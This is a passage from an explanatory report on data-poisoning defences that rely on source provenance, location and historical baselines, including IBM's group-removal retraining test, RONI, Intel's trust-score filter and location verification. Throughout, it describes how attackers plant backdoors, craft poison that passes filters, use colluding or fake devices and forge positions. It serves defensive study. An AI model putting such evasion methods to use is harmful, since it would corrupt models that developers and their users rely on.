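# Assessing the trustworthiness of a training data source from its location and its historical statistical pattern

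## Sources, locations and baselines

Developers retrain many machine-learning models on fresh data after release, because prices, diseases, slang and machinery change and a model trained only once becomes outdated. A firm might, for example, retrain a model every week on deliveries from 200 suppliers, including hospitals, factory sensors, phone users and websites. Before each run it has to decide which deliveries to admit, and its staff cannot read them all. Developers in this position rely on two quicker checks. They label each supplier trusted, unknown or untrusted according to where its data comes from, and they compare each delivery with what the same supplier sent before. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing division, advises customers both to use only trusted sources and to watch for shifts in the distribution of their training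 data, which can be an early sign of tampering.

### The basic terms

A source is the party, device, account or web address that a piece of training data came from. Its location is either a physical place, such as the hospital ward where a monitor is installed, or a network address, such as a web domain. A developer can infer something about what the data should look like from a physical place, since a thermometer in Oslo should not report 35°C in January. A web domain supports much weaker inferences, because whoever currently holds it chooses what it serves.

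Provenance is the record of where data came from, when, and what people or programs did to it. The *provenance* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary covers the chronology of a component's origin, development, ownership, location and changes. The entry lists ownership separately from location, and a check of location alone can miss a change of owner.

Industry has begun to standardise such records. The Data & Trust Alliance's *Data Provenance Standards* (2023), from a consortium of large companies, proposed eight fields for every dataset, including its source, legal rights, generation date, generation method and lineage. The standards body OASIS took up this work, and its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a draft of 7 May 2026 to public review. When Sparrell (2025), in *"Origin geography" history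 question*, asked the OASIS committee what one location field meant, a participant in the original drafting replied that it was the city, state or country where the data was collected or created. The scheme included physical location mostly because lawyers wanted it to help settle whether privacy law applied. Some other members wanted to know which places sent the most error-prone device data, a use closer to the subject of this report.

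A batch is the data that a source delivers at one time, and a baseline is a statistical summary of the source's earlier batches, including typical values, their spread, the share of blank entries and the mix of categories. Drift is a change in a source's distribution over time, and it often has innocent causes, such as a hospital buying a new scanner or the arrival of winter. A baseline that never changes will eventually flag every honest source, so developers update it, but an updated baseline shifts with the source whatever the cause of the change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, describes this trade-off in industrial plants. Operators retrain attack detectors on data from the running plant because its signals drift, which lets an attacker feed in imitations of corrupted sensor readings until the detector accepts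 the actual corrupted readings.

### Trusted, unknown and untrusted

The three labels are based more on common sense than on doctrine. Vassilev and colleagues recommend provenance records as one protection for training data, but their glossary defines neither provenance nor any class of source. *Data Provenance*, guidance from the American research organisation RAND, lists signals for scoring a source, such as citation counts and institutional affiliation, and ways to authenticate a document, such as digital signatures and hashes (short fingerprints that change when a file changes). It does not divide sources into classes. The Data & Trust Alliance's eight fields do not include a trust grade either. Each developer therefore defines the classes itself, and one firm may trust a source that another labels unknown. A workable version follows.

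| Label | Evidence for it | What the developer does with a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The developer has confirmed the source's identity and location, and its earlier batches held up under checking | Admits it, normally after a routine comparison with the baseline |
| Unknown | The source is new, its provenance is missing, or nobody has ever verified what it sent | Holds it for review, then admits or rejects it |
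| Untrusted | There is a specific ground for doubt: bad batches, a break-in, faulty equipment, a location with a record of abuse | Rejects it, or keeps it away from training for study |

Police forces use a similar but more developed scheme. *Completing an intelligence report*, the College of Policing's official guidance for British police, has officers grade every source as reliable, untested or not reliable. A reliable source must be competent and have given true information in the past. An untested source has either not informed the recipient before or given information that nobody has substantiated, and officers should try to corroborate its information before they act on it. Doubts about motive, competence or technical equipment can each justify a grade of "not reliable". The scheme also covers non-human sources such as security cameras.

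The same guidance has officers grade the information separately, from A, for information the source knows first-hand, to E, for information the officer suspects is false. Officers can therefore record that a reliable informant passed on hearsay. A single trust label for a data supplier doesn't make this distinction, so records that a hospital collected itself get the same label as records it bought from a broker.

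How a firm treats "unknown" sources matters more than how it treats trusted or untrusted ones. *A Framework to Support the Trust Process in News and Social Media* (2018) gives a general reason, which is that filtering ends in a yes or a no for whoever acts on the data, with no "half filters". A developer can soften this a little by capping how much any one source contributes, but each record still enters the training set or stays out. The label largely decides the outcome for trusted and untrusted sources, but for unknown ones the outcome depends on the reviewers and, when they run out of time, on the firm's default.

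Suppose 60 of the 200 suppliers are unknown and the reviewers can examine ten a week. If the firm admits the 50 still unreviewed after the first week, an attacker can submit data just by opening a new account. The "untrusted" label also becomes ineffective, because a banned supplier can return under another name and count as unknown. If the firm rejects the 50, the model learns nothing from new regions or new equipment, and no newcomer can build the record that would earn it trust. No policy for unreviewed suppliers avoids both problems. The size of the review team may matter as much as the wording of the policy, and the volume of outside data quickly exceeds what any team can review. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden manipulation of AI models, judge it impractical for any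 single organisation to vet its external datasets and models fully.

Mistakes about trusted sources are rarer but can spread further. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, describes defences that compare all other data with a set of verified clean examples. Some need only 100 examples. One of them, De-Pois, uses a fifth of the training data by default, or 10,000 pictures for a standard image collection. Its accuracy falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrinks toward half a per cent. A firm short of verified examples will be tempted to fill the set with data from suppliers it already trusts. If one of those suppliers is bad, the defence will compare all other data with a set that includes that supplier's data.

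### Origin, control and harm

A trust label can conflate three questions: whether the data came from this source, whether the source is still under the same control, and whether the data is harmless. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others, and each question requires different evidence.

A source's origin is the easiest to check. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file, and a matching hash shows that the file has not changed since someone recorded the original hash. Both checks can still pass after someone has stolen the key.

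Checking where data came from does not show who controls the source. Hackers once took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of two explosions. Automated trading programs treated the account as a trusted source and acted as if the US economy were about to decline. The message did come from the AP's account, so a check on origin would have passed it. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025) uses the episode to distinguish being trusted, which describes the recipient's attitude, from being trustworthy, which describes the source. A source can have either property without the other. A developer's list of trusted suppliers records the developer's attitudes, and it goes out of date without notice. Comparing new data with a baseline can help, because someone who takes over an account often sends different data, but the comparison helps less the better they imitate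 the previous owner.

Even when the first two answers are right, the question of harm remains open. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), which concerns the stored memory of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) and not training data, tests how well a defence based on provenance works when every label is correct. It contrasts this with work by a researcher named Louck on whether the labels can be made correct at all. Louck objects that an attacker can hide a bad origin, for instance by having a trusted tool repeat the material or by manufacturing agreement between apparently separate sources. The same worry applies to training data wherever a trusted supplier resells what it gathered elsewhere. The College of Policing addresses part of this problem by requiring that corroboration be independent and not trace back to the same original source.

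### Honest errors, careless attackers and careful ones

Poisoning means deliberately changing training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Most attackers want either to lower the model's accuracy across the board until it is useless or to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small mark in an image or an unusual phrase in a text. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, also describes attacks that make the model fail on a few particular inputs without a trigger.

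According to Vassilev and colleagues, a general loss of accuracy usually shows up in the performance figures that developers already monitor. Reese and colleagues write that a backdoor stays dormant during normal testing, so it does not show up in those figures. Attacks on models that keep learning have also happened outside the laboratory. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users it talked to in 2016, and the company withdrew it within a day after users had poisoned it. Attackers also submitted near-copies of one family of ransomware to the VirusTotal malware service and caused it to misclassify that family. Both attacks relied on the model being updated with whatever data arrived.

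Any check on a source has to handle three kinds of problem. The most common is presumably honest error, such as a failed sensor, a clerk who switches from pounds to kilograms, or a contractor who misreads the labelling instructions. Because nobody is hiding these errors, large ones tend to stand out against the baseline, unless they were there from the first batch and are therefore part of it. Honest data can also produce something like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues found that models learn false shortcuts on their own, for example by associating cows with grass, and that attackers could exploit these "natural" trojans much as they exploit planted ones.

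A careless attacker means harm but makes no effort to look normal. In *Winter Soldier*, for example, researchers made poison for language models without trying to disguise it, then ran an off-the-shelf text-quality classifier on it. The classifier rated all of the poison as low quality, so a developer who used that routine filter would have discarded it without suspecting an attack.

A careful attacker knows which checks the developer uses and shapes the data to pass them. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built poison that survived 11 data-level defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. They report that even a defender who knows exactly how the poison entered the dataset cannot filter it out. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, finds that most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective when poisoned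 samples look statistically ordinary. These results concern the content of the data, and a firm that refused the attacker's whole delivery because of its source would still be safe. But a careful attacker will anticipate this too, and may send months of good data first or take over a supplier that the firm already trusts.

### False alarms and misses

A check can miss poisoned deliveries or raise false alarms about honest ones. Suppose four of the week's 200 deliveries are poisoned, and the check flags three of them along with ten honest deliveries. Only about 5 per cent of honest deliveries are flagged, yet ten of the 13 suppliers under suspicion have done nothing wrong. This happens whenever poison is rare. A stricter threshold might catch the fourth poisoned delivery, but it would also flag more honest suppliers.

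*WAPP* (2026) describes a system that learns firewall rules from live web traffic, and reports a test of its trust filter on synthetic data with 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned records. The filter missed 40 of the 116, about a third. Later steps limited the damage, so the share of contaminated rules fell from eight in 11 without filtering to one in nine. The finished rules wrongly blocked about 2 per cent of legitimate test requests. The most useful of the filter's seven signals discarded values that occurred too rarely. The signal closest to a location check, a cap on how much any single network address could contribute, added nothing in these tests.

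Researchers have paid more attention to misses than to false alarms. *Utility Under Attack* points out that the usual measure, the share of attacks that succeed, does not show when a defence blocks too much. A filter that rejected every delivery would score perfectly. *SAGE* reports that defences which start with no trusted labels or examples tend to discard large volumes of clean data, and that several criteria for picking out clean samples did worse than random selection under at least one attack. A single threshold will also flag a small clinic more often than a large hospital, because the clinic's weekly figures cover fewer patients and vary more.

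## IBM's test of data grouped by the device it came from

A developer can also judge a supplier by training the model once with the supplier's records and once without them, and dropping the supplier if the model does better without. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues at IBM Research proposed this method in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017). To their knowledge, it was the first method for filtering out poisoned data to use provenance. They write that developers had until then mainly consulted provenance records after an attack, to work out who was responsible.

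The method assumes that someone who wants to poison a network of air-quality sensors can probably take over only a few of them, so most of the poisoned data will come from those few. The IBM team therefore groups records by a provenance feature, a field in the provenance record that is likely to separate poisoned data from clean data, such as the device, its firmware version, the user account or the location. The method then accepts or rejects each group as a whole. IBM's patent application, *Detecting And Mitigating Poison Attacks Using Data Provenance* (Baracaldo-Angel, Chen and colleagues, 2020), adds GPS coordinates, network addresses and "historical statistics", such as a source's reputation on social media, to the list of features. The method uses location only to decide which records to judge together and does not presume that one place is more trustworthy than another.

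### Rejection on negative impact

The idea of training with and without suspect data came from work on spam filters. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked a popular filter with emails that contained a whole dictionary. After training on these emails as examples of spam, the filter treated ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate mail.

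Their defence, rejection on negative impact (RONI), tests one email at a time. It draws 20 emails for training and 50 for testing, trains the filter with and without the candidate email, and counts how many more mistakes the candidate causes. It repeats this five times and averages the results. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between the two figures caught every attack email and raised no false alarms. The test was small, however, with 120 ordinary spam messages and 15 repetitions of each of seven attack variants.

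RONI failed against a second attack, in which the attacker tried to make the filter block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid. This kind of poison may not visibly affect how the filter classifies the emails in the sample, so RONI can miss it.

RONI also scales badly, because it needs at least one training run for every record. Grouping reduces this to roughly one run per source, or about 200 for the firm with 200 suppliers, however many records each sends. Grouping also makes the harm easier to detect, since a hundred poisoned records together change a model more than one does. Baracaldo-Angel and colleagues report that the grouped method ran two to three times faster than RONI in IBM's own timing test.

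### The two versions of the method

The first version needs a trusted set, which is a collection of records that somebody has verified by hand or that came from a tightly controlled source. It works as follows:

1. Sort all the other records into groups by the chosen provenance feature.
2. Train one model on all of these records, and a second on all of them except one group.
3. Score both models on the trusted set.
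4. If the second model is more accurate, flag the missing group as poisoned and delete it from the training data.
5. Repeat with the next group, using whatever data remains.

Since each deletion changes the data against which the method tests later groups, the order of testing can affect the outcome.

The second version is for developers who have no trusted data. It splits each group's records at random between a training half and an evaluation half. For each group, it again trains one model with the group and one without, but it removes that group's records from the evaluation half before scoring the models. If the model trained without the group does better, this version permanently removes the group from both halves.

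Baracaldo and colleagues use a small simulation to show why the evaluation half needs this extra step. They trained a logistic regression model, which estimates the probability that a point belongs to one of two classes, on numbers whose true dividing line was at zero. A poisoned source supplied mislabelled points, some far above zero and others only a little above it. The far points shifted the model's line upward, so its predictions matched the false labels on the nearer points.

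When the team removed the source from the training data alone, the line moved back to roughly the right position. The model's predictions no longer matched the false labels that remained in the evaluation data, so its measured accuracy fell from 82 to 78 per cent even though the model had improved. The poisoned source would therefore have passed. When the team removed the source from the evaluation data too, accuracy rose from 82 to 93 per cent and the method flagged the source. A developer without provenance records could not have removed it from the evaluation data, because they could not tell which records came from it.

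### What the experiments found

The 2017 experiments tested only the version with trusted data. The team simulated a network of devices and trained support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with the widest margin they can find. In the main test, 12 devices, two of them compromised, supplied 1,000 records, of which 200 were poisoned. The attack flipped the labels of real records and shifted their values toward the other class. The team measured accuracy on 5,000 separate clean records and averaged the results over 20 runs.

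Without a defence, the poison cut accuracy by about 20 per cent. The grouped method needed at least 120 trusted records to do better than no defence, and with 280 it came close to a model trained only on clean data. An improved RONI, which sets its threshold from trial runs, did poorly even with larger trusted sets.

A second test used pictures of handwritten digits and a stronger attack that adjusted each poisoned record step by step to do more damage. The grouped method already helped when it had 90 trusted records, and it filtered almost perfectly when it had 150. But the test had only 120 training records to filter, so near-perfect filtering needed more trusted data than untrusted data. A developer with that much trusted data could train on it alone, and the team did not report how well such a model would do.

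The results were less consistent when the team varied the number of records per device and the share of compromised devices. The table gives some of the average accuracies, in per cent.

| Records per device | Devices compromised | Clean data only | No defence | Grouped by device | Improved RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 90.47 | 50.14 | 75.36 | 50.58 |
| 10 | 60% | 78.85 | 50.00 | 57.09 | 50.00 |
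| 10 | 70% | 76.90 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| 50 | 10% | 93.06 | 85.79 | 83.43 | 89.04 |
| 50 | 20% | 92.98 | 62.09 | 72.84 | 65.91 |
| 50 | 70% | 91.36 | 50.00 | 56.29 | 50.00 |
| 70 | 70% | 92.56 | 50.00 | 59.77 | 50.00 |

With ten records per device and a fifth of the devices compromised, the undefended model did no better than a coin toss. The defence recovered about 25 percentage points, a large gain, but the result was still 15 points short of what clean data would have given.

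With 50 records per device and a tenth of the devices compromised, the defence did worse than no defence, at 83.43 per cent against 85.79. The likely cause is false alarms. When the defence wrongly flags an honest device, the model loses all of that device's data, and when there is little poison to remove, that loss can exceed the benefit. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that developers must choose the size of groups carefully for this reason. The original rule made false alarms likely because any improvement in accuracy, however slight, was enough to flag a group.

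The defence also weakened as the attacker took over most of the devices. With 70 per cent of devices compromised, it gave no benefit at ten records per device and only a modest one at 50 or 70. In a separate run with 100 records per device, the team reports no improvement once half the devices were compromised. Both models in each comparison had learned mostly from poisoned data, and removing one bad group from many made little difference. The team suggested a variant for such cases but did not test it. It would train a model on trusted data alone, then add one source at a time and reject any that made the model worse.

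A follow-up paper, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2018), replaced the "any improvement" rule with a calibrated threshold. The developer takes a group's worth of records from the trusted set, trains with and without them, and measures how much accuracy changes. Twenty of these trials give an estimate of an honest group's normal effect. The developer then flags a group only if removing it improves accuracy by more than the average change in the trials plus one standard deviation. With 300 trusted records, this version still improved accuracy when 70 per cent of the devices were compromised.

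One standard deviation is a fairly loose threshold. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 16 per cent of honest groups would exceed it by chance, or about 30 of the firm's 200 suppliers. The developer can raise the threshold but would then miss more poisoned data. When there are hundreds of groups, adding one hardly changes a model trained on all the others, so the team picks ten to 20 other groups at random, trains on those with and without the suspect group, and averages the results over several draws.

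The follow-up also used the handwritten digits to test the version without trusted data. This version improved the model when less than a quarter of the data was poisoned, but beyond that it did no better than having no defence.

### Where the assumptions fail

These results assume, among other things, that the attacker cannot forge the provenance records. The attacker in IBM's experiments could change a record's contents and label but not the field showing which device sent it. If an attacker could submit poisoned data under other suppliers' names, grouping would no longer separate bad data from good, and honest suppliers might be blamed. The developer must also choose the right field to group by. Grouping by firmware version is little help against an attacker who controls one factory's sensors if every factory runs the same firmware.

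The 2017 paper also treats sources as independent. Baracaldo and colleagues dropped that assumption a year later and showed how two devices can protect each other from removal when the developer has no trusted data. The first device sends poisoned data that shifts the model's dividing line. The second sends points that lie between the true line and the shifted one, with labels that match the shifted line. When the method removes the first device's data, the line moves back and the second device's points count as errors. In their simulation, this removal lowered accuracy from 89 to 78 per cent, so the method kept the first device's data. A similar trick can make an honest device's data look poisoned.

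The second device's data still resembles ordinary poison, and the method flagged it in the simulation. The team therefore recommends rechecking all the other devices whenever the method flags one. At worst, this raises the number of comparisons to roughly the square of the number of sources, so 200 suppliers could require up to 40,000 comparisons instead of 200. Testing the most suspicious devices first would save some of that work.

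In the 2017 experiments, compromised devices sent only poisoned data and honest devices sent only good data. The team chose this setup to simplify the analysis, but it favours the defence, because a careful attacker has good reason to send useful data along with the poison. Suppose a supplier sends 950 useful records and 50 poisoned ones. Removing the supplier removes them all, and if losing the useful records hurts the model more than losing the poisoned ones helps it, the supplier passes the test.

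The test can also wrongly flag an honest supplier with unusual data, because it measures accuracy only on the kinds of cases in the trusted set. If one hospital treats a rare disease that doesn't appear in that set, its records may slightly lower accuracy on the common cases while improving the model for patients with the rare disease.

All the comparisons in these experiments also measured overall performance, which is a suitable measure for detecting an attacker who wants to make the model useless. A source that planted a backdoor could pass without changing the score. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that backdoors preserve accuracy on clean data. Baracaldo and colleagues allow the developer to choose a measure that suits the attacker's goal, but the developer then has to guess that goal. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018)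 describes a version of RONI that measures only the effect on the attacker's presumed target. Poison can still evade this version when each item does little harm alone and the items mislead the model only in combination. Grouping the data would help if all those items came from one source.

Some attackers want a model to leak information rather than give wrong answers, and a test of accuracy does not measure leaks. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies contributors to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general language model to a particular task. A malicious contributor can poison a small share of the data so that the finished model leaks more of the instructions other people supplied.

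### What a signature adds

IBM's method assumes that provenance records are reliable, and cryptography can help make them so. Stokes, England and Kane (2021) designed a system at Microsoft for signing datasets, training software and finished models. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, they point out that developers copy training data widely and authenticate it weakly, often with only an old type of hash posted on a website.

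In this system, the creator of a dataset computes hashes of the data and its labels and puts them in a manifest, a small file that also describes the dataset and its origin. The creator signs the manifest with a private key, and a certificate authority certifies who owns the key. The service can enter the manifest in a public ledger that preserves the order of publication. Before training, the developer checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. When a developer builds one dataset from another, the new manifest refers to the old one, so later users can trace the chain of datasets.

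This protects against an insider who edits a stored dataset or someone who alters it in transit. It also avoids the trade-off between misses and false alarms of statistical tests, as long as the question is only whether the data has changed. Stokes and colleagues note that IBM's system did not use cryptographic hashes. Their design assumes that the computers, the signing service and the certificate authorities are all secure. They present it as a working web service but did not test it against poisoned data.

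Even an honest holder of a cryptographic key can sign poisoned data. Baracaldo-Angel and colleagues describe a city that puts air-quality sensors in tamper-resistant cases and gives each one a key. A polluting company releases a chemical beside a sensor on days when the air is otherwise clean. The sensor measures the chemical correctly and signs the reading, so every record is authentic, but a model trained on such readings learns that the chemical has little to do with bad air.

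Provenance still helps the city because it shows which sensor each reading came from. The city can group the readings by sensor and test whether the model improves when one group is left out. Signing makes IBM's groups trustworthy, but the city still needs this test to find out whether a group harms the model. In the preprint of their paper, Stokes and colleagues say their system mitigates "one class" of data poisoning, which is more accurate than "preventing" in the title.

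### Use on current models

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library, has ready-made code for both versions of IBM's method, and its documentation page *art.defences.detector.poison* lists them next to RONI. But there seems to be no published test of the method on a current large language model. Work on those models has mostly used other approaches. For example, four of the defences that Draganov and colleagues tested convert each prompt and answer into a list of numbers and use those numbers to pick out suspicious examples, without grouping them by source. The 2025 survey *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* still lists filtering by source, combined with provenance, among directions worth exploring, and identifies the reliability of the trusted sources as an unsolved problem.

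Cost probably explains much of this. A firm can retrain a small classifier 200 times in an afternoon, but nobody will train a frontier language model 200 times to check 200 suppliers. Fine-tuning is cheaper, so the method might be practical there if the developer can find a measure that reflects the harm it fears.

Another approach also groups data by source but avoids the repeated training. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) describes "source-based learning", which keeps each source's data separate during training. Each training step computes one adjustment to the model from each source's data, then combines the adjustments using a rule designed to tolerate bad ones. A supplier that sends a million poisoned records still contributes only one adjustment per step, so security depends on the share of bad sources rather than the number of poisoned records. Mathematical guarantees for such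 rules generally require a majority of honest sources, which an attacker can eliminate by opening enough accounts.

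## Intel's trust score from a sensor's record, time and place

IBM's test must retrain a model for every source it evaluates. *Utilizing Data Provenance to Defend Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Sultana, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a patent application from Intel, describes a filter that works before training starts. The filter uses both a source's location and its earlier data.

Sultana and colleagues' main example is a city's traffic cameras. Each camera sends pictures to a small nearby computer, called an edge device, which labels the vehicles. The edge device then forwards everything to the cloud, where the city retrains its model. The researchers assume that attackers can take over the cameras and edge devices but not the training server. An attacker might want to dodge parking fees, hide from the police or cause an accident, and may work with others.

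### What the filter records and computes

Each picture comes with a record of the device that took it, the process (the software or model that handled it), the time and the location. The edge device adds a similar record when it labels the picture, so the city can later tell a bad camera from a bad labeller. The device signs the data and the record together. The filter then works as follows:

1. Discard any data whose record fails authentication.
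2. Split the rest into short periods, such as an hour each.
3. Compute four values for each data point.
4. Run an outlier detector on these values and discard the outliers.
5. Train the model on the remaining data.
6. If the model still misbehaves after release, trace the training examples responsible to their sources, test how each source's data affects the model, and make the model "unlearn" any data that lowers its accuracy.

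| Value | What it measures | Metadata needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | How believable the device or labeller has been | Device |
| Data rate | How much the source sends in a given period | Device, time |
| Consistency over time | Whether the source's values keep the same distribution | Device, time |
| Agreement with neighbours | Whether nearby sources report similar values at the same time | Time, location |

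For the last step, Sultana and colleagues suggest several methods, including retraining with and without a source's data, much as IBM did. They do not name an outlier detector or define how close a neighbour must be. They say only that a Bayesian method, which updates an initial belief as evidence arrives, could produce the reputation score.

The four values also describe a source over a period, not a single picture. All the pictures one camera takes in the same hour would get the same values, so in practice the detector would keep or discard them together, much as IBM's method keeps or discards a whole group.

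### An example with five traffic cameras

In this invented example, five cameras, A to E, watch the same busy road. Each normally sends 100 labelled pictures an hour, and 12 per cent of them show lorries. An attacker takes over camera C, relabels most of its lorries as cars and adds extra pictures, so lorries make up only 2 per cent of its data. The last column compares each camera's share of lorries with the average share at the other four.

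| Camera | Reputation (0 to 1) | Pictures per hour | Change in lorry share since last week | Gap from the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D and E | 0.9 | 100 | None | 2.5 points |
| C | 0.9 | 150 | Down 10 points | 10 points |

Camera C stands out on three of the four values. The fourth, its reputation, is still high because the camera behaved well until today. If a slightly more careful attacker relabeled the existing pictures without adding any, the data rate would look normal too.

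Now suppose the attacker also takes over C's neighbours, first B and then D, and makes them report 2 per cent as well.

| Cameras under the attacker's control | Gap for camera C | Gap for an honest camera |
|---|---|---|
| C | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| B and C | 7.5 points | 5 points |
| B, C and D | 5 points | 7.5 points |

Agreement with neighbours is no longer a reliable measure once B and D collude with C. The honest cameras look more anomalous than the compromised ones, so a detector that relied on this value would discard the good data. Three matching cameras also make the change look real, as if the city had banned lorries from the road. Consistency over time still reveals the sudden drop, but an attacker could weaken that value too by relabelling a few more lorries each week.

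In the last variant, C is the only compromised camera, but since its first day it has reported a false position on a quiet residential street across town, where 2 per cent of vehicles are lorries. Its data rate is normal, its lorry share has always been 2 per cent, and its data agree with those of the honest cameras on that street. The check for agreement with neighbours fails again, this time because the filter compares C with the wrong cameras. C's reputation may even improve with each week of apparently good data.

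The signature does not help, because C signs the false position along with the pictures. Sultana and colleagues suggest protected hardware that could secure the record even on an untrusted device, but that hardware might still receive a fake GPS signal. For fixed cameras, the city can use the positions in its own installation records, which a developer who gathers data from strangers' phones does not have.

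### When the neighbours are honest

Adams, Beling and colleagues, in *Model-Based Trust Assessment for Internet of Things Networks*, measured how much reliable neighbouring sensors help in judging whether a sensor can be trusted. In a house with temperature, humidity and energy sensors, they predicted one humidity sensor's readings from the other sensors and the weather at the local airport. A reading far from the prediction got a low trust score. They then added three artificial faults to about a month of readings and compared their method with a standard outlier detector that used only the sensor's own readings.

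| Fault | Faulty readings caught using other sensors | Faulty readings caught using the sensor's own history |
|---|---|---|
| A constant error added to each reading | 100% | 6% |
| Random noise added to each reading | 32% | 21% |
| The sensor stuck at one value | 51% | 0% |

The comparison with other sensors also wrongly flagged only about 1 per cent of good readings, against 11 per cent for the history-based detector. With a reading every ten minutes, that is one or two false alarms a day instead of about 16. Both methods learned from the first month alone, and the house's humidity changed as winter turned to spring. A change in the weather affects the neighbouring sensors too, which probably explains much of the difference. The history-based detector missed the stuck sensor completely because its value lay within the normal range.

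The gains are large, but even the better method missed two-thirds of the noisy readings. Adams and colleagues tested faults in only one sensor while the others worked properly, so their results do not cover collusion.

### Forged positions and fake devices

Locations are easy to forge in crowdsourced sensing, where members of the public supply the data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, tested Waze, a navigation app that estimates traffic from its users' phones. They ran 1,000 simulated vehicles on one server and had them report slow driving along a remote Texas highway at night, when no real users were nearby. Waze showed a traffic jam within five minutes and kept showing it for the rest of the hour-long test.

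In a smaller test, three slow fake vehicles outweighed two fast ones that stood in for honest drivers. Waze gave extra weight to the speed of the majority, which helps against a few faulty phones but also helps an attacker who has many fake ones. Waze is a live map, not a training set, but a developer who trained a traffic model on these reports would have trained it on a jam that never happened.

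Wang and colleagues warn that if Waze ignored all inconsistent reports, attackers could disable the service by sending reports that conflicted with honest ones. Intel's filter might be open to the same abuse if it discarded every camera whose data conflicted with that of its neighbours.

Their defence relies on physical meetings. Two phones can confirm over short-range WiFi that they are close together, which a simulated vehicle cannot do with a stranger's phone. In a simulation with 10,000 honest users and 1,000 fake ones, the method ranked a random fake user as less trustworthy than a random honest one more than 98 per cent of the time when the attacker had only one real phone. The attacker needed about 500 real phones to make the ranking no better than chance. The defence therefore makes fake devices expensive to use, at least if real users meet as often as the simulated ones did.

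Restuccia, Saracino and Martinelli (2018), in *Practical Location Validation in Participatory Sensing Through Mobile WiFi Hotspots*, also had nearby phones confirm one another's locations. In their simulation, the system still worked when up to 40 per cent of users faked their location, but these attackers did not collude. The paper describes two forms of collusion. Absent users can confirm one another's false positions, or a user at the location can vouch for one who is elsewhere.

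To catch both, Restuccia and colleagues propose recording who has seen whom. A group whose members see only one another is suspicious, and so is a user seen by only one other person. The first rule assumes the group is small, and the whole system assumes nobody can create fake identities.

### When observers can establish a position

*Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2025) shows when observers can establish a device's position. In the model, each observer estimates its distance from the device, for example by timing the device's replies. The device can delay a reply to seem farther away, but it cannot seem closer than it is.

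Suppose a camera stands at the 4 km mark of a straight road, with observers at 0 and 10 km. To pass as a camera at 7 km, it must seem 7 km from the first observer and 3 km from the second. A delay can make the camera seem farther away but not closer, so it can't fool the second observer, who is really 6 km away. If the observers stand at 0 and 1 km, the camera must seem 7 and 6 km away when it is really 4 and 3 km away, and delays can achieve both.

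Milionis and colleagues prove that a reward system can make honest reporting the best strategy only if the device is certain to lie within the area the observers surround. They also prove that in general no such system withstands collusion, including when one owner runs both the device and some of its observers. The network's operator has to prevent collusion in other ways, such as restricting who may join. When the participants act separately, even a small chance that one observer is always honest makes truthful reporting the only stable outcome. The operator could arrange this by running an observer itself.

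In *Trust or Bust*, Shastri, Atrey and colleagues are more sceptical. They note that operators who earn money by proving they provide wireless coverage in a place can fake GPS coordinates and radio signals, and they argue that timing checks do not stop attackers who tamper with delays. But the proof by Milionis and colleagues implies that such tampering is a problem mainly when the observers do not surround the device or when some of them work for the attacker.

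Companies that collect data from the public already face this problem. Hivemapper's *Why is location verification important?* explains that the company, which gathers street pictures from drivers, needs several independent sources to confirm their coordinates. One source that helps is Helium, a wireless network of privately owned hotspots, but some of these hotspots may misreport their positions. A contributor called H-Baguette proposed giving each hotspot a trust score based on several kinds of data, including its stated location, network address, signal strength and contacts with other hotspots, because no single kind was enough to identify a fake position.

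### What Intel's simulation tested

Intel's application provides no evidence that its filter works. Sultana and colleagues write that they simulated the invention's effectiveness, but the results they describe concern only the attack. They used two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, and added a small pattern to some of the training pictures, changing the label of each altered picture to the next class. A model trained on the poisoned data read a 0 with the pattern as a 1, while a model trained on clean data read it as a 0.

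The simulation shows that the backdoor attack works. The pictures had no sources, times or locations, so the filter could not compute its four values. Sultana and colleagues do not report how many poisoned pictures the filter would catch or how many clean ones it would discard.

Tracing the source afterwards would have the same problem with backdoors as IBM's test, because the audit is also designed to find data that lowers accuracy. The city would have to run the audit on pictures that contain the trigger, and somebody would first have to notice that the model was getting those pictures wrong.

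### Weighting data by trust

Sultana and colleagues also suggest weighting data by trust instead of admitting or rejecting it. The model could then learn from the largest possible dataset while relying most on the best-documented sources. They do not report testing this idea.

An experiment in *Utility Under Attack* (August 2026) tested trust weights on an AI agent's memory. The experiment involves retrieval rather than training, so the model does not change. When the agent receives a question, software ranks its memory entries and gives the top 15 to the model, which answers from them.

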